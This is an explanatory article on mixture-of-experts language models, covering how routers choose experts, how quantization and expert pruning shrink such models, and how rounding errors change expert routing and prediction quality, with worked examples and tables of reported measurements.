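# Why quantization can fail on the routers and outlier weights of mixture-of-experts language models, and when pruning avoids these failures

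## What are routers, experts, quantization and expert pruning?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers learned during training. When the model runs, the computer multiplies these weights with the activations, which are the values flowing through the network. Most current models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Not All Experts are Equal* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea to 1991, and researchers applied it to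 transformers around 2020.

This design reduces computation because most of the network is idle for any given token, but the idle experts still take up memory. Engineers therefore shrink these models, mainly through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and expert pruning, which deletes whole experts. Quantization's rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, which can matter a great deal in two places: the choice of experts, where a small change in a score can send a token to a different expert, and a handful of extreme weights that the whole network depends on. Pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged but loses whatever the deleted experts contributed.

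### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Let $x$ be the vector that represents a token when it reaches the layer, and let the layer have $N$ experts. The router is a small matrix with one row $w_i$ per expert. Multiplying a row by the token vector gives the router logit $z_i = w_i \cdot x$, the raw score of expert $i$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

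$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

Top-k selection keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Write $T$ for that set and $E_i(x)$ for the output of expert $i$. The output of the layer is a weighted sum over the selected experts alone:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}$$

The $g_i$ are the gating weights. The division on the right, called renormalization, makes them sum to one again after the other experts are excluded. Lu and colleagues give this form for Mixtral 8x7B, an early open MoE model with eight experts per layer and $k = 2$.

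Suppose a layer has four experts with logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and $k$ is 2. Softmax converts the logits to weights of 0.57, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.03. The router keeps the first two experts and renormalizes their weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The third expert contributes nothing, although its logit is only 0.1 below the second's.

Softmax preserves order, so the ranking of the logits determines which experts run. The common denominator also cancels in the formula for $g_i$, so applying softmax to only the selected logits gives the same gating weights. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes the router this way.

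Renormalization can greatly increase the selected experts' weights when there are many small experts. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, measured this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer and $k = 8$. On Wikipedia text, the top eight experts held 0.182 of the softmax total, so renormalization multiplied their weights by about 5.5. Not every MoE model has a shared expert, but this one has one in each layer, which processes every token regardless of the router's scores. Its output is added to the sum as $g_{\text{sh}}\,E_{\text{sh}}(x)$, where $g_{\text{sh}}$ is its own gate.

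### Why memory is the problem

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba reports that its open model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them to process each token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes 48 layers with 128 experts each, eight of them active per token, and no shared experts.

*An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists a token vector of 2,048 numbers and an expert width of 768 for the base version of the model. Each expert consists of three 2,048 by 768 matrices, or about 4.7 million weights. With 128 experts in each of 48 layers, the experts total 29.0 billion weights, or 95% of the model, and each token uses one sixteenth of them. The routers total 12.6 million weights, roughly 0.04% of the model.

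Experts also hold most of the parameters in other models. Lu and colleagues put the experts' share of Mixtral 8x7B at about 96%, and Chen and Yao counted 89.6% of parameters in the routed experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

*DPMA* (Irureta, Imaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that all of these experts have to stay in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), because the next token may need any of them. Software can keep idle experts in ordinary computer memory instead, but it must then fetch them over a much slower connection. In practice, experts don't stay idle for long. *EAC-MoE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a GPU handles a long text or many requests at once, the router sends different tokens to different experts, and the layer ends up computing the output of every expert.

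The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits, the usual format for a finished model, Qwen3-30B-A3B needs 61 GB, which requires a data-centre GPU. At 4 bits it needs 15.3 GB, which fits on a 24 GB consumer card with some room left for the working memory that long texts require. At 2 bits it needs 7.6 GB.

### Rounding weights to fewer bits

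Quantization stores each weight as a small integer and keeps one ordinary number, the scale, for each group of weights. An integer stored in $b$ bits can take only $2^b$ values, so 4 bits allow 16 values and 2 bits allow four. In the simplest scheme, the scale $s$ equals the largest absolute weight in the group divided by the largest integer available. Round-to-nearest quantization then replaces each weight $w$ with the integer $q$ closest to $w/s$, and dequantization recovers the approximate weight $\hat{w} = s \cdot q$.

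For the four weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and −0.56, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10 with 4 bits and integers from −7 to 7. With 2 bits and the integers −1, 0 and 1, the scale is 0.70 / 1 = 0.70.

| Weight | 4-bit integer | Restored | Error | 2-bit integer | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.14 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
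| −0.56 | −6 | −0.60 | 0.04 | −1 | −0.70 | 0.14 |

The rounding error is never more than half the scale, so a smaller scale gives a more accurate copy. Because the largest weight in the group sets the scale, a single extreme weight makes the rounding coarser for all the other weights in the group.

The 2-bit column leaves one of its four levels unused because a symmetric grid has as many steps below zero as above. An asymmetric scheme uses all four. In the version given by Chowdhury and colleagues, the scale is the full range of the weights divided by $2^b - 1$, and a second stored number, the zero-point, shifts the grid to cover that range. For the four weights above, the scale becomes 1.26 / 3 = 0.42. The restored values are 0.84, −0.42, 0 and −0.42, and the worst error drops from 0.32 to 0.14, although the largest weight is no longer exact.

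Rounding each weight to its nearest level ignores the effect on the layer's output. GPTQ, a widely used method (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), works through the model layer by layer and uses calibration data, a small sample of text, to keep each layer's output close to the original. It minimizes $\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$, where $W$ is the original weights, $\hat{W}$ the rounded weights and $X$ the layer's inputs. It rounds the weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to compensate for the error.

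GPTQ is a form of post-training quantization. It starts from a finished model and takes hours. Quantization-aware training instead trains the model further with the rounding included, so that the weights can adapt to it. This can give better results at low precision, but Chowdhury and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for large models, and most work on MoE models uses post-training quantization.

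In the notation for quantization schemes, W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. This is weight-only quantization. The chip usually has to dequantize the weights to 16 bits before multiplying them with the activations, so the multiplication is no faster; the speedups that Frantar and colleagues report come from moving fewer bytes out of memory. Schemes that also round the activations can use the chip's low-precision arithmetic. One example is W8A8-FP8, which uses 8-bit floating-point numbers for both weights and activations and is described in *Compression Schemes*, a guide for users of the vLLM serving software. Chen and colleagues concentrate on weight-only quantization because, they argue, the weights cause most of the memory pressure in MoE models.

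Red Hat AI's *Qwen3 30B A3B quantized.w4a16* applies GPTQ to the running example, with a symmetric grid and one scale for every 128 weights. The scales add an eighth of a bit per weight if each takes 16 bits. The recipe also leaves some parts at 16 bits, including the routers and the input and output tables that link tokens to vectors. With these additions, the weights should take about 16.6 GB, compared with 15.3 GB in the simple calculation. The average score on one standard set of six tests fell from 67.62 to 66.60, but the score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell much more, from 34.81 to 28.12.

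### Deleting, merging and skipping experts

Expert pruning deletes whole experts and their rows in the router, which then ranks only the remaining experts. Deleting half the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B would remove 14.5 billion weights and leave about 16 billion, or 32 GB at 16 bits per weight. Like GPTQ, expert pruning usually uses calibration data, in this case to choose the experts whose removal should harm the model least.

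Researchers first pruned experts in machine translation, where a model that serves a few languages has little need for experts that specialize in other languages. Lu and colleagues then applied the technique to general MoE language models without retraining them. Removing two of the eight experts in each layer of Mixtral let the model run on one 80 GB GPU instead of two and made it about 1.2 times as fast. Every token still passes through two experts, so the arithmetic per token stays the same, and much of the speedup presumably comes from no longer splitting the model across two GPUs.

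Merging combines several experts into one. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) describes methods that group experts by their routing patterns or by the similarity of their outputs, then average the weights within each group. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) analyses merging methods in which the merged expert $\tilde{E}$ receives the gating weights of both experts it replaces, so that $g_i E_i(x) + g_j E_j(x)$ becomes $(g_i + g_j)\,\tilde{E}(x)$. The router can then no longer vary the balance between the two from token to token, whereas after pruning it still weights each surviving expert separately.

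Skipping keeps every expert in memory but leaves some out of the computation as the model runs. For $k = 2$, Lu and colleagues skip a token's second expert when its routing weight is less than a fraction $\beta$ of the first expert's. They set $\beta$ for each layer to the median ratio of the two weights on calibration data, so roughly half of the tokens skip their second expert. Chen and colleagues skip an expert for a whole input if the tokens select it less often than some fraction of the average. They call this dynamic pruning, but it is a form of skipping because it saves time and not memory. Lowering $k$ for all tokens also saves only time, as Chen and Yao observe.

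### Measuring the damage

The most common measure of how much a model has suffered is how well it still predicts ordinary text. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A certain and correct prediction scores zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean NLL per token, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it:

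$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \text{PPL} = e^{\text{NLL}}, \qquad \text{NLL} = \ln \text{PPL}$$

Here $t$ is the number of predicted tokens and $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. Lower is better for both NLL and perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the NLLs are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their mean is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that splits its probability evenly among four tokens every time.

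A difference in NLL corresponds to a ratio of perplexities. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 3.84 for Mixtral 8x7B at 16 bits. GPTQ raised it to 4.16 at an average of 3.03 bits per weight, and to 5.51 at 2.06 bits. The 16-bit model's NLL is 1.35, and quantization increased it by 0.08 and 0.36 respectively. An increase of 0.36 multiplies perplexity by 1.43, whatever the starting perplexity.

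Perplexities from different papers are rarely comparable, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens and how much preceding text it is given. In Hugging Face's guide, GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 19.44 on separate blocks of text and 16.44 when the blocks overlap by half. A compressed model can still be compared with its own original, as long as both are tested the same way.

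Even then, lower perplexity does not always mean higher accuracy. When Chen and Yao tuned the gating weights of their 35-billion-parameter model, one setting gave the lowest perplexity and a different one gave the highest accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Lasby and colleagues object more broadly that neither perplexity nor the usual multiple-choice scoring requires the model to write anything. A model can rank four given answers correctly and still fail to write a working program, so they also test compressed models on code, mathematics and creative writing.

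## How does quantization change which experts a token is sent to?

A rounding error changes a router's choice only if it reorders experts near the top-k cut-off. Some tokens then go to experts that the original model would not have chosen, and so pass through different weights. Chen and colleagues call this expert shift.

### Two errors in one logit

Quantization can introduce an error into both factors of the router logit $z_i = w_i \cdot x$. If $\Delta w_i$ is the error in the router's row and $\Delta x$ the error in the token vector, the new logit is

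$$\hat{z}_i = (w_i + \Delta w_i)\cdot(x + \Delta x) = z_i + \Delta w_i \cdot x + w_i \cdot \Delta x + \Delta w_i \cdot \Delta x$$

The last term is the product of two small errors, so it is usually negligible. The term $\Delta w_i \cdot x$ comes from rounding the router's own weights and disappears if the router stays at 16 bits. The term $w_i \cdot \Delta x$ remains even then, because it comes from errors in all the computation before the router.

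Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EAQuant*, isolate the first term by comparing the router's logits before and after quantizing it, using the same token vector both times. Chen and colleagues isolate the second by keeping the router's weights at their original precision and comparing its logits for the original vector with those for the vector that the quantized model produces.

The errors in the token vector come partly from rounding the weights of the attention block just before the router and of the attention blocks and experts in all earlier layers. They can also come from the key-value cache. This cache stores the two vectors, a key and a value, that attention reads for every earlier token, so that software does not have to recompute them for each new token. It grows with the length of the text, so engineers often quantize it too.

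In *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, Gu (2026) mainly used OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers and $k = 8$. Gu simulated quantizing only the cache, to 4 bits, and left the routers at 16 bits. Tokens still changed experts, purely because the routers received slightly different vectors.

### From a small error to a different expert

In a layer with four experts, logits of 2.10, 1.46, 1.41 and 0.30, and $k = 2$, the router selects experts 1 and 2. Its margin, the gap between the logits of the last selected expert and the first one left out, is 0.05. Quantization could lower expert 2's logit and raise expert 3's by the same amount.

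| Error on experts 2 and 3 | New logits | Selected experts | Gating weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.10, 1.46, 1.41, 0.30 | 1 and 2 | 0.655 and 0.345 |
| −0.02 and +0.02 | 2.10, 1.44, 1.43, 0.30 | 1 and 2 | 0.659 and 0.341 |
| −0.03 and +0.03 | 2.10, 1.43, 1.44, 0.30 | 1 and 3 | 0.659 and 0.341 |

The gating weights barely change, and they are the same in the last two rows, but the output differs. With errors of 0.02 it is $0.659\,E_1(x) + 0.341\,E_2(x)$, and with errors of 0.03 it is $0.659\,E_1(x) + 0.341\,E_3(x)$. The extra 0.01 of error replaces about a third of the mixture, so the output jumps by $0.341\,(E_3(x) - E_2(x))$. The harm depends on how much the two experts' outputs for the token differ. Gu notes that the output can change smoothly through a tie only if the experts changing places have almost no weight.

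The margin sets a limit below which no swap can happen. Let $m$ be the margin and $\varepsilon_i$ the total error in logit $i$. Take any selected expert $a$ and any expert $b$ that the router left out. Their logits differ by at least $m$, so if every error is smaller than $m/2$,

$$\hat{z}_a - \hat{z}_b = (z_a - z_b) + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b > m - \frac{m}{2} - \frac{m}{2} = 0$$

Every selected expert therefore still ranks above every expert left out. The limit in the example is 0.025, so errors of 0.02 were harmless but errors of 0.03 were not.

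Larger errors make a swap possible but not certain, because a swap between $a$ and $b$ requires $\varepsilon_b - \varepsilon_a$ to exceed the gap between their logits. Adding 0.5 to every logit therefore causes no swap, and neither does raising expert 2 while lowering expert 3. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, a 2026 study by Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues, puts the threshold at the full margin, which is correct for the difference between two errors but twice as large as it should be for each error taken separately.

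Some newer models replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each logit into a score between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Value-and-Structure Alignment for Routing-Consistent Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts Models*, point out that a logit error changes these scores most when they are near 0.5. An error of 0.03 moves a score of 0.5 by about 0.0075, but a score of 0.95 by only 0.0014. The sigmoid preserves the order of the logits, however, so the same swap condition holds wherever the router ranks experts by these scores alone.

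### How thin the margins are

The margin of 0.05 in the example is typical of real models. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured margins in instruction-tuned versions of OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on several kinds of text. The median margin ranged from 0.047 to 0.078, and 62–79% of routing decisions had a margin below 0.1. So for half of all decisions, a swap can no longer be ruled out once logit errors reach between 0.024 and 0.039.

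Felicio left the routers uncompressed in bf16, a common 16-bit format. At 4 bits, 40–57% of the expert sets still changed, counting one set per token per layer. The bf16 format itself has only eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values are 0.031 apart between 4 and 8, and 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16. For logits of that size, a typical margin is only one or two of these steps. Felicio suspects that exact ties between logits explain part of the effect of routing changes at 8 bits, where the other errors are small.

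Thin margins also help predict which tokens will change experts. In Gu's experiment, when a token that changed experts was compared with one that did not, the token that changed had the smaller margin about 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The prediction is imperfect partly because the size of the error varies between tokens, and a large error in a token's vector can change its experts even when the margin is wide.

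Most swaps involve experts close to the cut-off. On OLMoE, Sakthivel and colleagues found them overwhelmingly at the eighth and ninth ranks, while the top few experts almost never changed. Experts that drop out of the selection also tend to stay near the cut-off under much coarser rounding. When Chen and colleagues quantized DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which selects 6 of 64 experts, to 2 bits, 95.9% of the dropped experts still ranked in the top 16.

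### How errors pass from layer to layer

Each block in a transformer adds its output to the token vector instead of replacing it, so an error in the vector reaches every later router unless a block in between cancels it. If the error makes a router swap one expert for another, the difference between the two experts' outputs also enters the vector, and the next attention block and router receive a vector that is further from the unquantized model's.

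In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed this without compression. They ran the same weights in two programs whose arithmetic differs slightly and compared their scores for the next token. In a model without experts, the differences stayed close to zero, as expected from rounding. In an MoE model, most differences were also small, but a few were very large, and these grew more pronounced as the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

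From measurements on OLMoE, Gu concludes that the damage from quantization builds up through one change of experts after another, rather than through steady amplification of the error at each layer. The layer-by-layer growth factors for the error in the token vector multiply to 56.7 over the whole model, but the token vector also grows as it passes through the layers. Relative to the vector's length, the error grew by a factor of only 1.84. The first layer alone contributed a factor of 2.19, so the later layers together slightly reduced the relative error.

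Errors also pass from token to token. A distorted token vector produces distorted keys and values, which attention uses when it processes later tokens. Park and colleagues add that when the model writes its own text, a change of experts can alter the next word, which all later computation then depends on. Many experiments avoid this effect by giving the original and quantized models the same fixed text, so their counts may understate how far the two models diverge over a long answer.

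### Counting the swaps

Sakthivel and colleagues counted how often quantization changed which experts were selected in three models. They loaded each model at 16 bits, recorded the experts it selected at every layer for 100 prompts in the style of the MMLU test, and repeated this after quantizing the same weights to 8 and 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library. Repeated runs at the same precision gave identical results, so none of the changes they report come from random variation between runs.

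One common measure compares the original set of experts $A$ with the new set $B$. The Jaccard drift is one minus the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one expert out of $k$ changes, the two sets share $k - 1$ experts and contain $k + 1$ between them, so $J = 2/(k+1)$. One swap therefore gives $J = 0.222$ when $k = 8$ and $J = 0.286$ when $k = 6$. To compare models, Sakthivel and colleagues multiply the fraction of selected experts that changed by $k$, which gives the average number of swaps per token in each layer.

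| Model | Experts per layer | $k$ | Layers with experts | Swaps at 8 bits | Swaps at 4 bits | Jaccard drift at 4 bits | Selected experts changed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 16 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.114 | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 + 2 shared | 6 | 26 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.130 | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 48 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.166 | 10.0% |

The correction reverses the order of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE at 4 bits. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has more Jaccard drift but fewer swaps. Swaps are the right measure of how often an expert crosses the cut-off, but the percentage in the last column is more useful for measuring how much of a layer's work has moved to other experts. That percentage is again higher for DeepSeek-V2-Lite than for OLMoE.

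These averages are per layer. Across all layers, quantization swaps about 8 of a token's 128 expert selections in OLMoE, 12 of 156 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 38 of 384 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The swap counts also agree with Felicio's figures. Two swaps at one position produce less Jaccard drift in total than one swap at each of two positions, so the average swap count and average drift can be used together to estimate how the swaps are spread across positions. If no position had more than two swaps, about 46% of the expert sets in OLMoE and 54% in Qwen3-30B-A3B changed at 4 bits. Both are within Felicio's range of 40–57%, although the two studies used different text and quantization methods.

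Qwen3-30B-A3B drifts most on every measure, which Sakthivel and colleagues associate with its finer division into experts. Having more experts probably puts more candidates close to the cut-off. But errors can also build up over three times as many layers as in OLMoE, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations.

Drift depends on the number format as well as the number of bits. The 4-bit format behind the OLMoE figure, NF4, spaces its 16 levels to suit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights. Another 4-bit format, FP4, caused 34% more Jaccard drift on the same model. Drift also shrinks less than the rounding steps do. On a symmetric grid, 8 bits allow steps about 18 times finer than 4 bits, but on OLMoE, 4 bits caused only 2.4 times as many swaps as 8 bits. One likely reason is that the library's 8-bit mode also rounds most of the activations, which adds errors.

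An average can also obscure how tokens are distributed across experts. Fu and colleagues found that lower precision made this distribution more uneven, with some experts receiving far fewer tokens and others too many.

A token can be sent to different experts even without quantization. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the unquantized Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 mathematics problems in two programs, one for generating text and one for training. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. This happens because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If the differences had been independent across the 48 layers, they would have affected more than 99% of tokens, so the differences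 must cluster in certain tokens. Anyone who compares a quantized model in one program with its original in another will therefore count some expert changes that quantization did not cause.

### Why most of the drift remains when the router is not quantized

Sakthivel and colleagues repeated the 4-bit test on OLMoE with all 16 routers left at 16 bits. Jaccard drift fell by 20%, from 0.114 to 0.091, although the model's predictions became slightly worse. At 8 bits, drift fell by only 9%. The remaining drift has to come from the term $w_i \cdot \Delta x$, because the routers apply exact weights to token vectors that quantized attention blocks and experts have already distorted.

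In a second test, Sakthivel and colleagues quantized only the first few layers of OLMoE to see how far these distortions reach.

| Layers quantized, from the first | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard drift | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |

Quantizing only two of the 16 layers produced more than half as much drift as quantizing all of them. If all of this drift had occurred in those two layers, it would have averaged 0.50 there, or between two and three expert swaps per token in each layer. That is far higher than any other drift measured on this model, so most of the swaps must have happened in later layers, whose routers and experts were not quantized.

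Sakthivel and colleagues conclude that rounding the routers causes about a fifth of the drift and upstream errors cause the rest. This split may understate the effect of rounding the routers, because when two independent errors combine, their squares add. If drift is roughly proportional to the typical size of the logit errors, then leaving the routers unquantized reduced those errors to 0.80 times their size under full quantization, and their squares to 0.64 times. Rounding the routers would then account for 36% of the squared error, and quantizing the routers alone would produce about 60% as much drift as quantizing everything. Leaving them unquantized removes only a fifth of the drift because the larger, upstream error remains.

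The comparison between models is also uneven, because bitsandbytes does not recognize the form in which DeepSeek-V2-Lite stores its router weights and so left its routers at 16 bits. All of its 0.47 swaps per token therefore came from upstream errors. If OLMoE's routers had also stayed at 16 bits, it would have about 0.42 swaps per token at 4 bits instead of 0.53, so DeepSeek-V2-Lite may be the less stable of the two at that precision.

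## How much of the lost quality comes from changed routing?

A quantized model can predict text less well because its routers send some tokens to different experts and because its rounded weights give less accurate outputs whichever experts the tokens reach. Counting the routing changes doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each cause. The distinction matters because restoring the original routes can repair only the damage caused by changed routing.

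### Why correlation cannot answer the question

Sakthivel and colleagues measured Jaccard drift and the increase in NLL for 16 quantization settings of OLMoE-1B-7B and found a correlation of +0.907 between the two. But coarser rounding increases both, so they would rise together even if changed routes did no harm.

They also measured how far the router's softmax weights moved, using the KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. This divergence correlated at +0.855 with the loss and +0.978 with drift. Because the divergence and drift are so closely linked, data from sixteen versions of one model cannot show which of them matters. Neither measures the error in the experts' outputs, which is the main rival explanation for the loss.

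In a few settings, drift and loss do not change in proportion. The 8-bit mode of the bitsandbytes library keeps columns of activations at 16 bits if they contain values above a threshold. Across four thresholds, drift stayed between 0.048 and 0.052 while the increase in NLL ranged from 0.003 to 0.054. Sakthivel and colleagues also found that quantizing all 16 layers of OLMoE, instead of only the first four, raised drift by 40% but loss by only 9%. Drift can therefore be a poor guide to loss, although these results don't show how much loss the drift itself causes. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) gives a similar warning about models made by merging the weights of others.

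### Running one model on another model's routes

A more direct test changes the routes and the weights separately. Researchers record which experts the original and quantized models select for a text, then run each model with the other's routes. With the two unaltered models, this gives four runs.

Let $L$ be the NLL of a run. Its first subscript gives the weights and its second the routes, with $o$ for original and $q$ for quantized. Routing's share of the loss can then be measured in either model:

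$$s_{\text{original}} = \frac{L_{oq} - L_{oo}}{L_{qq} - L_{oo}}, \qquad s_{\text{quantized}} = \frac{L_{qq} - L_{qo}}{L_{qq} - L_{oo}}$$

The left-hand share is the damage from giving the original model the quantized model's routes, and the right-hand share is the improvement from giving the quantized model the original's routes. They are equal only if the damage from changed routing and the damage from other quantization errors add up without interacting.

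Chen and colleagues made all four runs on two models at 3 bits and transferred the experts' scores along with the selection. The table gives their results as increases in NLL, converted from perplexity.

| Weights | Routes | Mixtral 8x7B perplexity | NLL increase | DeepSeek-MoE-16B perplexity | NLL increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 3.84 | 0 | 6.51 | 0 |
| original | quantized | 4.17 | 0.082 | 6.76 | 0.038 |
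| quantized | original | 4.21 | 0.092 | 6.81 | 0.045 |
| quantized | quantized | 4.65 | 0.191 | 7.17 | 0.097 |

For Mixtral, changed routing accounts for 43% of the lost quality (0.082 / 0.191) when measured in the original model and 52% ((0.191 − 0.092) / 0.191) when measured in the quantized one. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the shares are 39% and 53%. By this measure, changed routing does about as much harm as rounding the weights.

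In both models, the combined damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects (0.174 for Mixtral), possibly because the two errors partly push the output in the same direction. If damage grows with the square of the total error, the combined damage equals that sum when the errors are unrelated and exceeds it when they point the same way.

The 3-bit models in the route experiment were unusually damaged. Quantization raised their NLL two to two and a half times as much as it did in Chen and colleagues' main comparison, where GPTQ at 3.03 bits gave perplexities of 4.16 and 6.82. Changed routing may not account for half of the lost quality in a 3-bit model quantized more carefully.

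At still lower precision, restoring Mixtral's original routes recovered very little of the lost quality. *GEMQ* (2026) describes a version with an average of 1.5 bits per expert weight, in which about 41% of expert selections had changed. Replacing its router logits with those recorded from the original model lowered its perplexity only from 9.66 to 9.29. This reduced NLL by 0.039, or 4% of the total increase of 0.923. On a second collection of text, C4, the replacement recovered 3% of the increase.

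Retraining the routers of the same 1.5-bit model lowered its perplexity to 7.69, which recovers about a quarter of the lost NLL. The original routes are evidently no longer the best once the experts have changed this much. A route transplant therefore measures only how much the original routing would recover, and the best possible routing could recover far more.

### Smaller estimates from OLMoE

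Sakthivel and colleagues ran full-precision OLMoE using the routes chosen by its 4-bit version, over 119,952 token positions. The original model's NLL was 2.2767. It rose to 2.2790 with the 4-bit routes and to 2.3633 in the fully quantized model. The changed routes alone reproduced 0.0023 of the total increase of 0.0866, or 2.7%. As a check, they replayed the original model's own routes, and the NLL matched the baseline to every printed digit.

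They attribute the other 97.3% to weight error. But they did not run the quantized weights on the original routes, so the 97.3% also includes any damage that appears only when weight error and changed routing combine. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this combined effect accounted for 9% of the lost quality for Mixtral and 14% for DeepSeek-MoE-16B.

Gu made all four runs on OLMoE, but quantized the key-value cache instead of the weights. Here $L_{qo}$ is the loss with a 4-bit cache and the original routes, including the original gating weights. In one set of runs, quantizing the cache raised NLL by 0.0757. Changed routes accounted for 0.0092 of this (12%) in the original model and 0.0175 (23%) in the quantized one. Gu's main estimate for the quantized model is higher, at 31% (95% confidence interval 20–41%). The share averaged 31.3% over five repetitions and was 43% on text held back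 for a final test.

When software stored the cache in 4 bits instead of simulating it, the total quality loss was only 0.0082. Routing's share of that loss was 19%, with an interval for the share that includes zero. Gu also rounded the weights of OLMoE's experts to 3 and 4 bits, and gives a lower bound of 11.5–12.3% for routing's share of the resulting loss.

These percentages are net figures; the effects on individual tokens are much larger but partly cancel out. Among tokens whose expert set changed in the layer where Gu checked for swaps, the new routes made the prediction worse 57% of the time and better otherwise. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the harmful changes added 0.204 to the NLL and the helpful ones removed 0.182, for a net increase of about 0.022. A small shift in either amount would change the net effect considerably, which may be one reason the estimates vary from run to run.

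The damage from swapping an expert also depends on how later layers respond. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) describes replacing experts at three layers in each of two models. The effect on the model's preference between two answers depended on both the new expert's output and which experts the later layers then selected. Similarly, Gu found that 55% of the net routing damage from the quantized cache came from tokens whose experts had changed only in earlier layers. Adding up the immediate effect of each swap would leave out these later effects.

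### Counting changed words instead of loss

Felicio measured a different outcome, how often a compressed model's most probable next token differs from the original model's. Felicio ran compressed versions of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B twice, first normally and then with every router's logits replaced by the original model's, which restores the original expert sets and gating weights. Routing accounted for 7–15% of the changed tokens at 4 bits and 48–66% at 8 bits.

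These shares are not directly comparable with shares of NLL. Felicio found that for a given model and text, the number of changed tokens grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence between the original and compressed models' predictions. A 7–15% fall in changed tokens therefore corresponds to a fall in KL divergence of about 14% ($1 - 0.93^2$) to 28% ($1 - 0.85^2$), which is more comparable to an increase in NLL. The same conversion gives 73–88% for the 8-bit figures.

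Most of the damage at 8 bits may thus come from routing, but that damage is small. In Sakthivel and colleagues' tests, the 8-bit version of OLMoE had an NLL only 0.003 higher than the original's. As noted earlier, exact ties between 16-bit logits may also inflate routing's share at 8 bits.

### Why the estimates disagree

The experiments that measured NLL give shares from 3% to 53%:

| Study | Model | Quantized part | NLL increase | Routing's share, original model | Routing's share, quantized model |
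|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | weights, 3 bits | 0.191 | 43% | 52% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | weights, 3 bits | 0.097 | 39% | 53% |
| *GEMQ* | Mixtral 8x7B | weights, 1.5 bits in experts | 0.923 | not measured | 3–4% |
| Sakthivel and colleagues | OLMoE-1B-7B | weights, 4 bits | 0.087 | 2.7% | not measured |
| Gu | OLMoE-1B-7B | cache, 4 bits | 0.076 | 12% | 23–31% |

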